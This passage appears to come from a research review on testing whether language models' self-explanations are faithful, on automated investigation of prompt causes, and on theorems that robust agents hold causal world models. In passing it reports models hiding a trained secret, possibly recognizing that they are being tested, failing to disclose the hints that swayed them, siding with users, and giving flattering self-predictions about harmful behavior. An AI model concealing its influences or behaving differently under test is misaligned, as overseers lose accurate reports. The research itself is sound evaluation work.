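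$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%.

The study mostly compared existing records, such as those of heart patients, that differed in at most two entries, which avoids creating impossible patients. The explanations of all 18 models helped the predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. Averaged over models, the gain was 43% for diabetes records but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation. Randomness in the models' answers partly explains why the gains weren't larger. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 36%, and even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78%.

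### Investigating an unexpected mistake

Records like these have a short, known list of entries that could matter, but ordinary conversations do not. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a four-step automated system called CHIVE to find the causes of odd behavior in such conversations.

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
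2. **Screen.** A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behavior in a single response, and this question stays fixed from then on.
3. **Investigate.** The second model edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways. For each edit, it collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behavior occurs.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed cause.

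In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. The call randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the original names seem to have caused it.

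Each investigation supplies up to four claims for later tests. Each claim states that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured shift was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard the rest. The table applies this rule to some of the edits to Gemma's prompt.

| Edit | Mistakes | Shift in points | Claim |
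|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | | |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% | −83 | True |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% | −67 | True |
| Ask for bugs in the function | 43% | −43 | Discarded |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% | −30 | Discarded |
| Add a comment explaining the parameters | 73% | −13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | +7 | False |

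CHIVE also writes an explanation of each behavior. In this case, it lists as refuted the idea that Gemma was trying to be helpful by not mentioning a bug, even though asking for bugs halved the mistakes. This example supports Karvonen and colleagues' decision to take their labels only from the measured shifts and not to treat the explanations as ground truth.

Three filters remove unsuitable claims. The first drops behaviors with a vague cause, such as a story's details making a certain character name more likely. The second makes each edit again from its description and drops the claim if the result does not recur. A description such as "remove this character from the story" can be carried out in many ways, and some behaviors depend on the exact wording. The third drops claims based on confounded edits, which changed more than one thing. For Gemma, applying these filters and keeping equal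 numbers of true and false claims reduced 4,433 claims to 1,294.

### Tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools for interpreting a model's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into separate features, each with a short label.

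A predictor model read Gemma's transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It either had only the transcript or could also use one tool up to five times. The table shows the AUC, which is the chance that a random true claim gets a higher estimate than a random false one.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
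|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two clearly lowered Gemini's. The tools also did not help when the model under study was Qwen3-8B, even when it reasoned before answering. Varying how often the predictor could use a tool, or how much of the transcript the tool covered, changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004. Restoring the filtered claims did not change the conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

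The tools did change individual predictions. In one case, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as a default value for an unrelated function, and replacing the default stopped the behavior. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor inferred that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and lowered its probability for the true claim from 56% to 32%.

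Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools fail because their outputs almost never contain an explicit causal link between the edited feature and the behavior. The outputs usually include both, but a judge found such a link for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). This cannot be the whole reason, since transcripts rarely contain such links either and still allow fairly good predictions. More basically, the outputs seem to add little to the transcript. The judge found weaker clues to a causal link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding these clues to the transcript-only prediction raised the AUC by 0.001.

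The same kinds of tools have helped investigators find behaviors that developers trained a model to hide. The activations of a model trained to hide a secret word, for example, may represent a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, which is easy to notice. In CHIVE's cases, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, so nothing looks unusual.

The test also favors the transcript reader, because it includes only causes that a prompt edit can reveal. The tools could not intervene on the model, since that would come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. The tools might still be useful where no clean edit exists, such as when a tester suspects that a model has recognized that it is being tested but hasn't said so. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for the tools in those cases, but it is only indirect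 evidence.

### Asking for the smallest change

A tester can ask the model itself, rather than an outside predictor, what would change its answer. In an early version of this test, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) had models reverse the sentiment of a paragraph with as few edits as possible. The tester then gives the edited text back to the model to see whether its verdict flips. This step needs a new conversation because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) found that the second verdict can change considerably if the first verdict and the request for an edit remain in the model's context.

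In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) measured how close models come to identifying the smallest change that would reverse their own verdict. One of their datasets contained 1,600 imaginary houses, covering every combination of certain floor areas and numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Each model first judged whether every house was worth more than $1.5 million. For any given house, the team could then look up the nearest one that received the other verdict.

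When the team asked OpenAI's o3 for a change to a house that would flip its verdict, the change always did. But the changes were much too large. On average, they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by 42% of the dataset's full range. When the edited house had to be above $1.5 million, o3 proposed the largest possible house in 46% of cases. When the team asked for the smallest change, o3's edits became too small, and only about 40% flipped the verdict. Across seven models and three datasets, the models found the exact smallest change 3% of the time without that instruction and 15% of the time with it.

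Mayne and colleagues checked several possible reasons for the failures. Unstable verdicts explained little, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, because 91% of its failed edits to income records also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. Difficulty measuring distance did not explain o3's failures, since it always identified the nearest of four houses correctly. In 30 samples of reasoning from a DeepSeek-R1 model, however, there was no attempt to predict the model's own verdict, and the reasoning often described the verdict as if another model would give it. Telling the model to predict its own verdicts raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

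Later work found that larger models do better on ordinary text. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point increase in the share of edits that flipped the model's verdict.

This is weak evidence that larger models have better self-knowledge, because a model can pass the test just by understanding film reviews. Changing "excellent" to "terrible" would flip almost any competent reader's verdict. The house test is harder because the price at which a particular model changes its verdict is not common knowledge. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that when a model was first asked to identify its reasons, its edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people had marked, but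 less likely to flip its verdict. Judging the edits by how sensible they looked would therefore have favored the less faithful ones.

### Training models to predict their own responses

Training might help models predict their own behavior. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own transcripts with a claim from CHIVE and trained them to answer yes or no. Qwen3-8B learned from about 37,000 claims that Claude Opus had investigated, and Qwen3.5-397B learned from about 40,000 claims from its own investigations. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. This held even for simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehavior, which the training data did not include.

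The skill also partly transferred to planted hints, which the training had not targeted. Each hint was either a user's opinion on a moral question or a suggested answer to an exam question. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model predicted that removing the hint would change its answer. An ideal model would score 100 where the hint affected its answer and 0 where it did not.

| Model | Opinion mattered | Opinion did not | Exam hint mattered | Exam hint did not |
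|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82 | 9 | 83 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67 | 12 | 75 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32 | 3 | 62 | 3 |

Qwen3-8B initially answered yes in nearly every case. It learned to tell the cases apart but still gave many false alarms on exam hints. The larger model rarely gave false alarms but still missed most of the hints that mattered.

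Training models to write full explanations was less successful. On new investigations, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confidently worded even though they were often wrong.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A second model reads this reasoning and predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. Training then reinforces reasoning that leads to correct predictions. The prediction score rose by about 35 points with planted hints, but only by about 2 with general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question.

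The two figures use different scales, so the contrast is less exact than it looks. The score for hints is

$$\sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers detected} \times \text{share of other answers cleared}},$$

while the score for general changes is plain accuracy. Still, the gains with hints were clearly large. On one task, the share of influenced answers that the second model detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. After training, a model that sided with a user on a moral question wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

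The general gains were small and partly unrelated to the reasoning. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved because the answers themselves became easier to predict, even for a reader who never saw the reasoning. Hase and Potts found no transfer between hints and general changes. Training on hints that favor an answer did little for hints against one, where the score rose only from 53 to 57. The models seem to have learned when to report following a certain kind of hint, rather than to state more generally what their answers depend on.

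Even when a model admits in its reasoning that some information influenced it, it may not tell the user. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, asked models to end each answer by naming any supplied information they had relied on. The team then removed the information to see whether the answer changed. They scored each model by averaging its accuracy on influenced answers and its accuracy on uninfluenced ones. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. A model trained to admit influence in its reasoning scored 0.74 when judged by that reasoning but 0.50 when judged by its final statement.

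Training the final statement directly raised four open models' scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. A model trained on shuffled labels performed at chance, so the gain did not come from learning the format. The training had to cover several kinds of information, because a model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting its reliance on other sources.

### Self-knowledge or good general prediction

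A model could predict its own responses using some access to how it works, or using what it has learned about how language models usually behave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tried to separate these explanations with nine tests of behavior, including one that measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. The models received the exact test questions and predicted their own rates under different conditions. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the measured rates. The correlation was 0.28 when the same models were asked about "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when other models' predictions about themselves were averaged. Asking a model about itself rather than AI agents in general mainly made the answer more flattering, lowering predicted rates of harmful behavior by 15 percentage points.

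General knowledge of models predicts a particular model's behavior well only where models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that just 4% of the reliable variation in which subjects a model finds hard is specific to that model, so a model that predicts this well has not shown self-knowledge. In some tests of whether agents follow policies, about 97% of the reliable variation is model-specific. A model that predicts its own behavior poorly in those tests has missed something it could in principle have known.

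*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports opposing evidence. When the study replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gain in prediction fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. The study attributes the difference to privileged self-knowledge. But the other model was explaining its own answer and may have weighed the facts differently. The result shows that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, but that information could be as simple as a general belief, such as that age matters greatly in heart disease. A model can express such a belief without any view of its own workings.

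A stricter test is to train a second model on the same data about the first. Karvonen and colleagues trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict Qwen's responses, and Llama did as well as Qwen. Qwen likewise did as well as Llama at predicting Llama's responses. In contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B was better than other models at learning to predict how activation patching would change its own output. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ, but suggest that their varied conversations may require so much general learning that any advantage from self-access had not yet appeared.

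In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a model's reports can depend on its own processing. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answers would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed. The labels came from the model's behavior before this training. The training slightly altered that behavior, so some labels became out of date. On new cases where the old and new behavior differed, the model's reports matched the new behavior 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks. This required a penalty that kept the model's behavior close to the original; without it, the reports matched the old behavior better.

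Guo and colleagues also patched activations in the model trained on hints. Patches that changed its answer tended to change its report in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, so the report seems to share some computation with the answer. The model may in effect work out its answer with and without the hint and compare the two, which requires no insight into how it reaches either one. Such a report would still have an advantage for users over general prediction, because it could remain accurate when the model's behavior changes.

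## When behaviour under interventions implies a causal model

The tests described so far show how a policy responds to the particular changes a tester tried. Richens and Everitt proved that if a decision-maker does well after every change in a very large class, a tester can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from the decision-maker's policies alone. The decision-maker must therefore have learned the information in that model, whatever its design.

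### Regret after an intervention

In the invented loan example from the first section, a steady job causes both savings and repayment. Suppose a bank gains 10 on each loan that is repaid, loses 40 on each default, and sees only whether an applicant has savings. Savers repay 82% of the time, so on average the bank gains 1 by lending to a saver and loses 11 by lending to a non-saver. The best policy is to approve only the savers.

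Now someone opens a savings account for every applicant. The repayment rate among savers falls to 70%, and each loan loses 5 on average. The best policy is now to refuse everybody, which earns 0. A bank that goes on approving savers has a regret of 5, where regret is the shortfall from the best available policy:

$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U].$$

Here $U$ is the payoff, $\pi$ the policy in use and $\pi^*$ the best policy for the same situation.

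The bank cannot learn from its records how to avoid this regret, because the records would look the same if savings helped people to get steady jobs. Opening the accounts would then raise the overall repayment rate to 82%, and approving everybody would be right. A bank that decides well after the intervention must therefore have some information about which causal model is true.

The theorem concerns local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that uses only its own value. Examples are fixing the variable, adding a constant to it, flipping "yes" to "no", and hiding an input from the policy. A mixture applies one intervention with probability $q$ and another the rest of the time.

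If an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every such mixture, then in almost all environments that meet the assumptions below, its policies determine a causal model with

$$|P'(v \mid \text{causes of } v) - P(v \mid \text{causes of } v)| \le \gamma(\delta)$$

for every variable $v$ in the model. $P$ is the true probability and $P'$ the recovered one. The error $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when regret is zero, and grows linearly while regret is small. The model covers everything that affects the payoff, including facts such as savings that matter only because the agent sees them. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

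### Reading a probability from a switch

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with two hidden yes-or-no variables. In the bank's case, these can be whether an applicant has a steady job, $J$, and whether they repay, $R$. The bank now sees nothing about individual applicants, but it knows which intervention is in force. The tester knows the payoffs and wants to find the probabilities.

Let $p$ be the repayment rate under $do(J=0)$, when nobody has a steady job. A loan then gains $10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40$ on average. The bank refuses, which shows only that $p$ is at most 0.8. To learn more, the tester mixes in $do(R=1)$, under which everybody repays and each loan gains 10. If $do(J=0)$ applies with probability $q$, the average gain is

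$$q(50p - 40) + 10(1-q),$$

which is zero at $q = 0.2/(1-p)$. As the tester raises $q$ from 0, the bank switches from approving to refusing at $q = 0.4$, so $p$ must be 0.5.

Under $do(J=1)$ the bank approves, so the tester mixes in $do(R=0)$, under which everybody defaults. The switch now comes at $q = 0.8/p$, and the tester finds it at 0.889, which gives a repayment rate of 0.9. Setting the job changes repayment, and the theorem assumes there are no causal cycles, so the arrow must go from job to repayment. Finally, the tester does not intervene on the job and again mixes in $do(R=1)$. A switch at 0.667 gives an overall repayment rate of 0.7, midway between 0.5 and 0.9, so half of the applicants have steady jobs. The tester has now recovered the whole causal model from approvals and refusals alone. For longer chains of causes, the method starts next to the payoff and works backwards, with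 one unknown probability at each step.

Regret makes the point where the bank switches decisions less precise. In the mixture with $do(J=0)$, the average gain from approving is $10 - 25q$. A bank with a regret of up to 1 might switch anywhere between $q = 0.36$ and $q = 0.44$, so a tester can only place the repayment rate between 44% and 55%. Halving the regret roughly halves this range, to between 47% and 52%. If a steady job raised repayment by only two points, the tester could not detect the effect at either level of regret, so the recovered model may leave out weak causal links.

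### How far the assumptions hold

The proof assumes that the decision does not affect the environment. This holds for a program that reads medical scans but not for a robot, and only roughly for lending, because a loan changes the borrower's finances. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without this assumption, for agents whose actions change their surroundings, and applies it to sequences of decisions.

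The best policy must also depend on the environment. If a government guaranteed every loan, approving everybody would always be best, and the bank's decisions would reveal nothing about jobs. In rarer cases, the decisions could fail to reveal a variable because its effects cancel exactly, as when it changes the spread of the payoff but not its average. Richens and Everitt show that such exact cancellations have zero probability if the environment's parameters are drawn at random. This result is less reassuring for systems that people have designed to keep things in balance.

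Coverage is a much more demanding assumption. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions: leave it, flip it, set it to 1 or set it to 0. Twenty such variables allow more than a trillion combinations, even without counting mixtures of interventions. The agent must do well under all of them, including those on variables it cannot see. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer changes to have learned a less complete model. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) adds that the method needs unlimited exact queries, and lists as an open problem how many sampled decisions it would take. The tester must also know the payoff, because many combinations of a goal and a causal model fit the same behavior.

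The assumption furthest from ordinary testing is that the agent has a policy for each intervention. The theorem concerns $\pi(d \mid x, \sigma)$, where $x$ is what the agent observes and $\sigma$ is the intervention in force. An ordinary counterfactual test compares $f(x)$ with $f(x')$ for a fixed model $f$, which receives no signal that anything has changed.

Suppose a tester changes a savings entry from "no" to "yes" and the bank's model switches from refusal to approval. Approval is right if the new file represents someone who opened the account herself, but wrong if the bank opened it. The model receives the same file either way, so no fixed response can be right in both situations, and low regret in both requires further information about where the file came from.

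An agent could get that information without an announcement. For example, a bank might notice that every recent applicant has savings, when only half used to. In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), the agent keeps a running estimate of both the current state and which environment it is in. Richens and Everitt's theorem covers such agents if they achieve low regret, because they could still achieve it if they were given an announcement and ignored it. But a model that reads one file at a time has no such evidence. With a language model, a tester can come closer to the theorem's conditions by stating in the prompt that the bank has opened an account for everybody, then checking whether savings still affect the decision.

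### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goal instead. Suppose a robot's grip works 70% of the time. A tester asks it to choose between two goals for its next 100 attempts: at most $r$ successes, or more than $r$. A capable robot should change its choice when $r$ is near 70, so the value of $r$ at which it switches again reveals a probability.

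Their theorem covers goals made of up to $n$ steps in an environment that the agent can fully observe. If the agent always succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent, a tester can recover the probability $P$ of any transition between states with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition that happens half the time, guaranteeing an error of at most 10 percentage points takes goals of 51 steps if the agent is perfect, and 101 steps if it succeeds half as often as the best agent. Long goals therefore require an accurate model even from an agent that often fails. Goals that concern only the next moment require no model, because an agent can be optimal for all of them even when the transition probabilities cannot be inferred from its policy.

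Pursuing many goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to interventions. An agent can plan perfectly if it knows how likely each next state is, even if it doesn't know whether one part of that state causes another. In the bank example, the agent could predict which applicants have both jobs and savings without knowing what would happen if someone gave every applicant savings.

### Average performance and individual cases

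A guarantee that covers every goal is hard to satisfy. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states, and each agent failed completely on some goals. The models recovered from these agents were still fairly accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

Nayebi (2026) explained this in *What Capable Agents Must Know* by proving similar results for average regret. These results also cover agents that act partly at random, and some apply to agents that see only part of their environment. When an agent with partial observation bets on whether an event will happen, its choice reveals only whether the event is more likely than not. If the agent chooses between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, the tester can estimate the event's probability by varying that chance until the agent's choice switches. With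 ten lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, and an agent with no regret, the typical error in the estimate is at most 5 percentage points.

Nayebi also proved that even exact knowledge of every action's effects does not, in general, determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. The borrower who defaulted in the first section is an example. Two models that predicted the same effects for every intervention on applicants as a group implied different answers about her. An agent could have zero regret under every intervention without favoring either answer. Choosing between them requires assumptions about how one person's luck carries over from one situation to the other. Counterfactual fairness depends on such answers, so good performance under interventions cannot establish it without those assumptions.

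Average results may hide a weakness where it matters most. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore certifies an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, using the true probability as a reference. In a maze with 625 positions, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions, but it often went round in circles when the goal involved a pen and paper on uncertified ones. A tester with limited time can therefore concentrate on the few steps that a task depends on.

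### Whether the model is inside the agent

A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects to calling the recovered causal model the agent's world model. It takes a world model to be a part of the agent's machinery that the agent consults. Richens and Everitt prove only that an outsider can reconstruct a causal model by asking the right questions. Similarly, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem lets an observer derive a utility function from consistent choices, but does not show that the chooser calculates with one.

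The objection is right about the agent's internal workings, and Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem does not show whether or how an agent uses its model. But the comparison with utility functions understates the result. As they point out, an observer can fit beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. The causal model in these theorems has to match the real environment, and a random agent's choices would not reveal it. An agent whose choices do reveal it must therefore have acquired true information about causes, in some form.

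Suppose a lookup table lists the bank's best decision for every intervention and every mixture. A tester could recover the causal model from the points where the decisions switch, so the theorem applies to the table too. Yet no entry represents the effect of jobs on repayment. If the loss on a default changed from 40 to 20, the table would still give the old decisions, while an agent that calculated with a causal model could work out new ones. Covering every intervention therefore guarantees that the causal information can be recovered, but not that the agent has a component representing it that a developer could find and correct.

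Finding such a component requires interventions inside the network, such as the interchange interventions described earlier. Richens and Everitt cite a network trained on the board game Othello. When researchers edited its internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to fit the edited position. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence risks circularity, because requiring sensible responses to such edits already assumes a causal model. The risk of circularity seems limited as long as the experiment could have given the opposite result.

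### What a finite set of tests can establish

Real tests cover far fewer cases than the theorem requires. A file with 20 yes-or-no facts has 1,048,576 possible versions. If a policy passes tests on 10,000 of them, it might follow the intended rule everywhere, or it might store those 10,000 answers and decide the other million or so cases in any way. Even a small network can do this. Levine cites a result that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any answers to $n$ cases with $d$ inputs, which here means 20,020 parameters. More tests shrink the untested region, but they cannot rule out every such policy unless they cover every possible file.

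Random sampling gives a weaker guarantee. If the tester draws 10,000 new cases at random after training and the policy passes them all, its failure rate on cases from that source is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee does not extend to other kinds of cases, as Bench-Capon's networks showed.

Each additional intervention makes the causal information that a policy must contain more precise. Suppose the tester tries only two mixtures of $do(J=0)$ and $do(R=1)$, and the bank correctly approves at $q = 0.3$ and refuses at $q = 0.5$. The repayment rate without a steady job must then be between 33% and 60%. If the bank instead decided correctly at 0.39 and 0.41, the rate would have to be between 49% and 51%. The bank could pass either test by looking up its decisions in a table with two entries, so neither test shows what it would do after a different intervention.

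### Why one failure can outweigh many passes

The claim that a policy applies all six conditions of Bench-Capon's benefit covers every possible file. One wrong decision on a valid file refutes it, but a correct decision doesn't show that the policy will handle the untested files correctly. One decision that changes when only age changes proves the weaker claim that the policy sometimes uses age, and no number of unchanged decisions on other files can rule that claim out. If the policy decides partly at random, both tests need repeated runs to distinguish a real difference from chance.

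How much a result should change the tester's mind depends on the cases and the answer key. Suppose the tester initially thinks a policy is equally likely to apply all six conditions or only four. The four-condition shortcut is right on about 99.8% of ordinary cases, but it wrongly approves a third of near misses, applicants who fail exactly one condition. The table shows the probability that the policy applies all six conditions, given each result.

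| Result | Perfect answer key | 1% of expected answers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary passes | 55% | 55% |
| 10 near-miss passes | 98% | 98% |
| One ordinary failure | 0% | 46% |
| One near-miss failure | 0% | 3% |

Passing a hundred ordinary cases is weak evidence that a policy follows the full rule, because the shortcut would usually pass them too. Passing ten near misses is much stronger evidence, but the 98% figure holds only if the full rule and this shortcut are the only possibilities. A policy that had memorized the ten cases would also pass.

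A single failure of either kind is decisive when the answer key is perfect. If the key contains a few wrong answers, though, a failure on an ordinary case is almost no evidence, because an error in the key is a more likely explanation than a rare mistake by the shortcut. The edits therefore need checking before anyone counts the failures.

Even a valid failure does not show what went wrong inside the system. Lu and colleagues make no claim about their agent's knowledge of uncertified transitions, because the agent may have had a wrong model of them or planned badly with a good one. A bank's model that approves savers after the bank has opened their accounts may likewise contain the information that savings don't affect repayment but not use it. The failure shows that the model's decisions don't depend on the right facts, but not whether the model has learned those facts.
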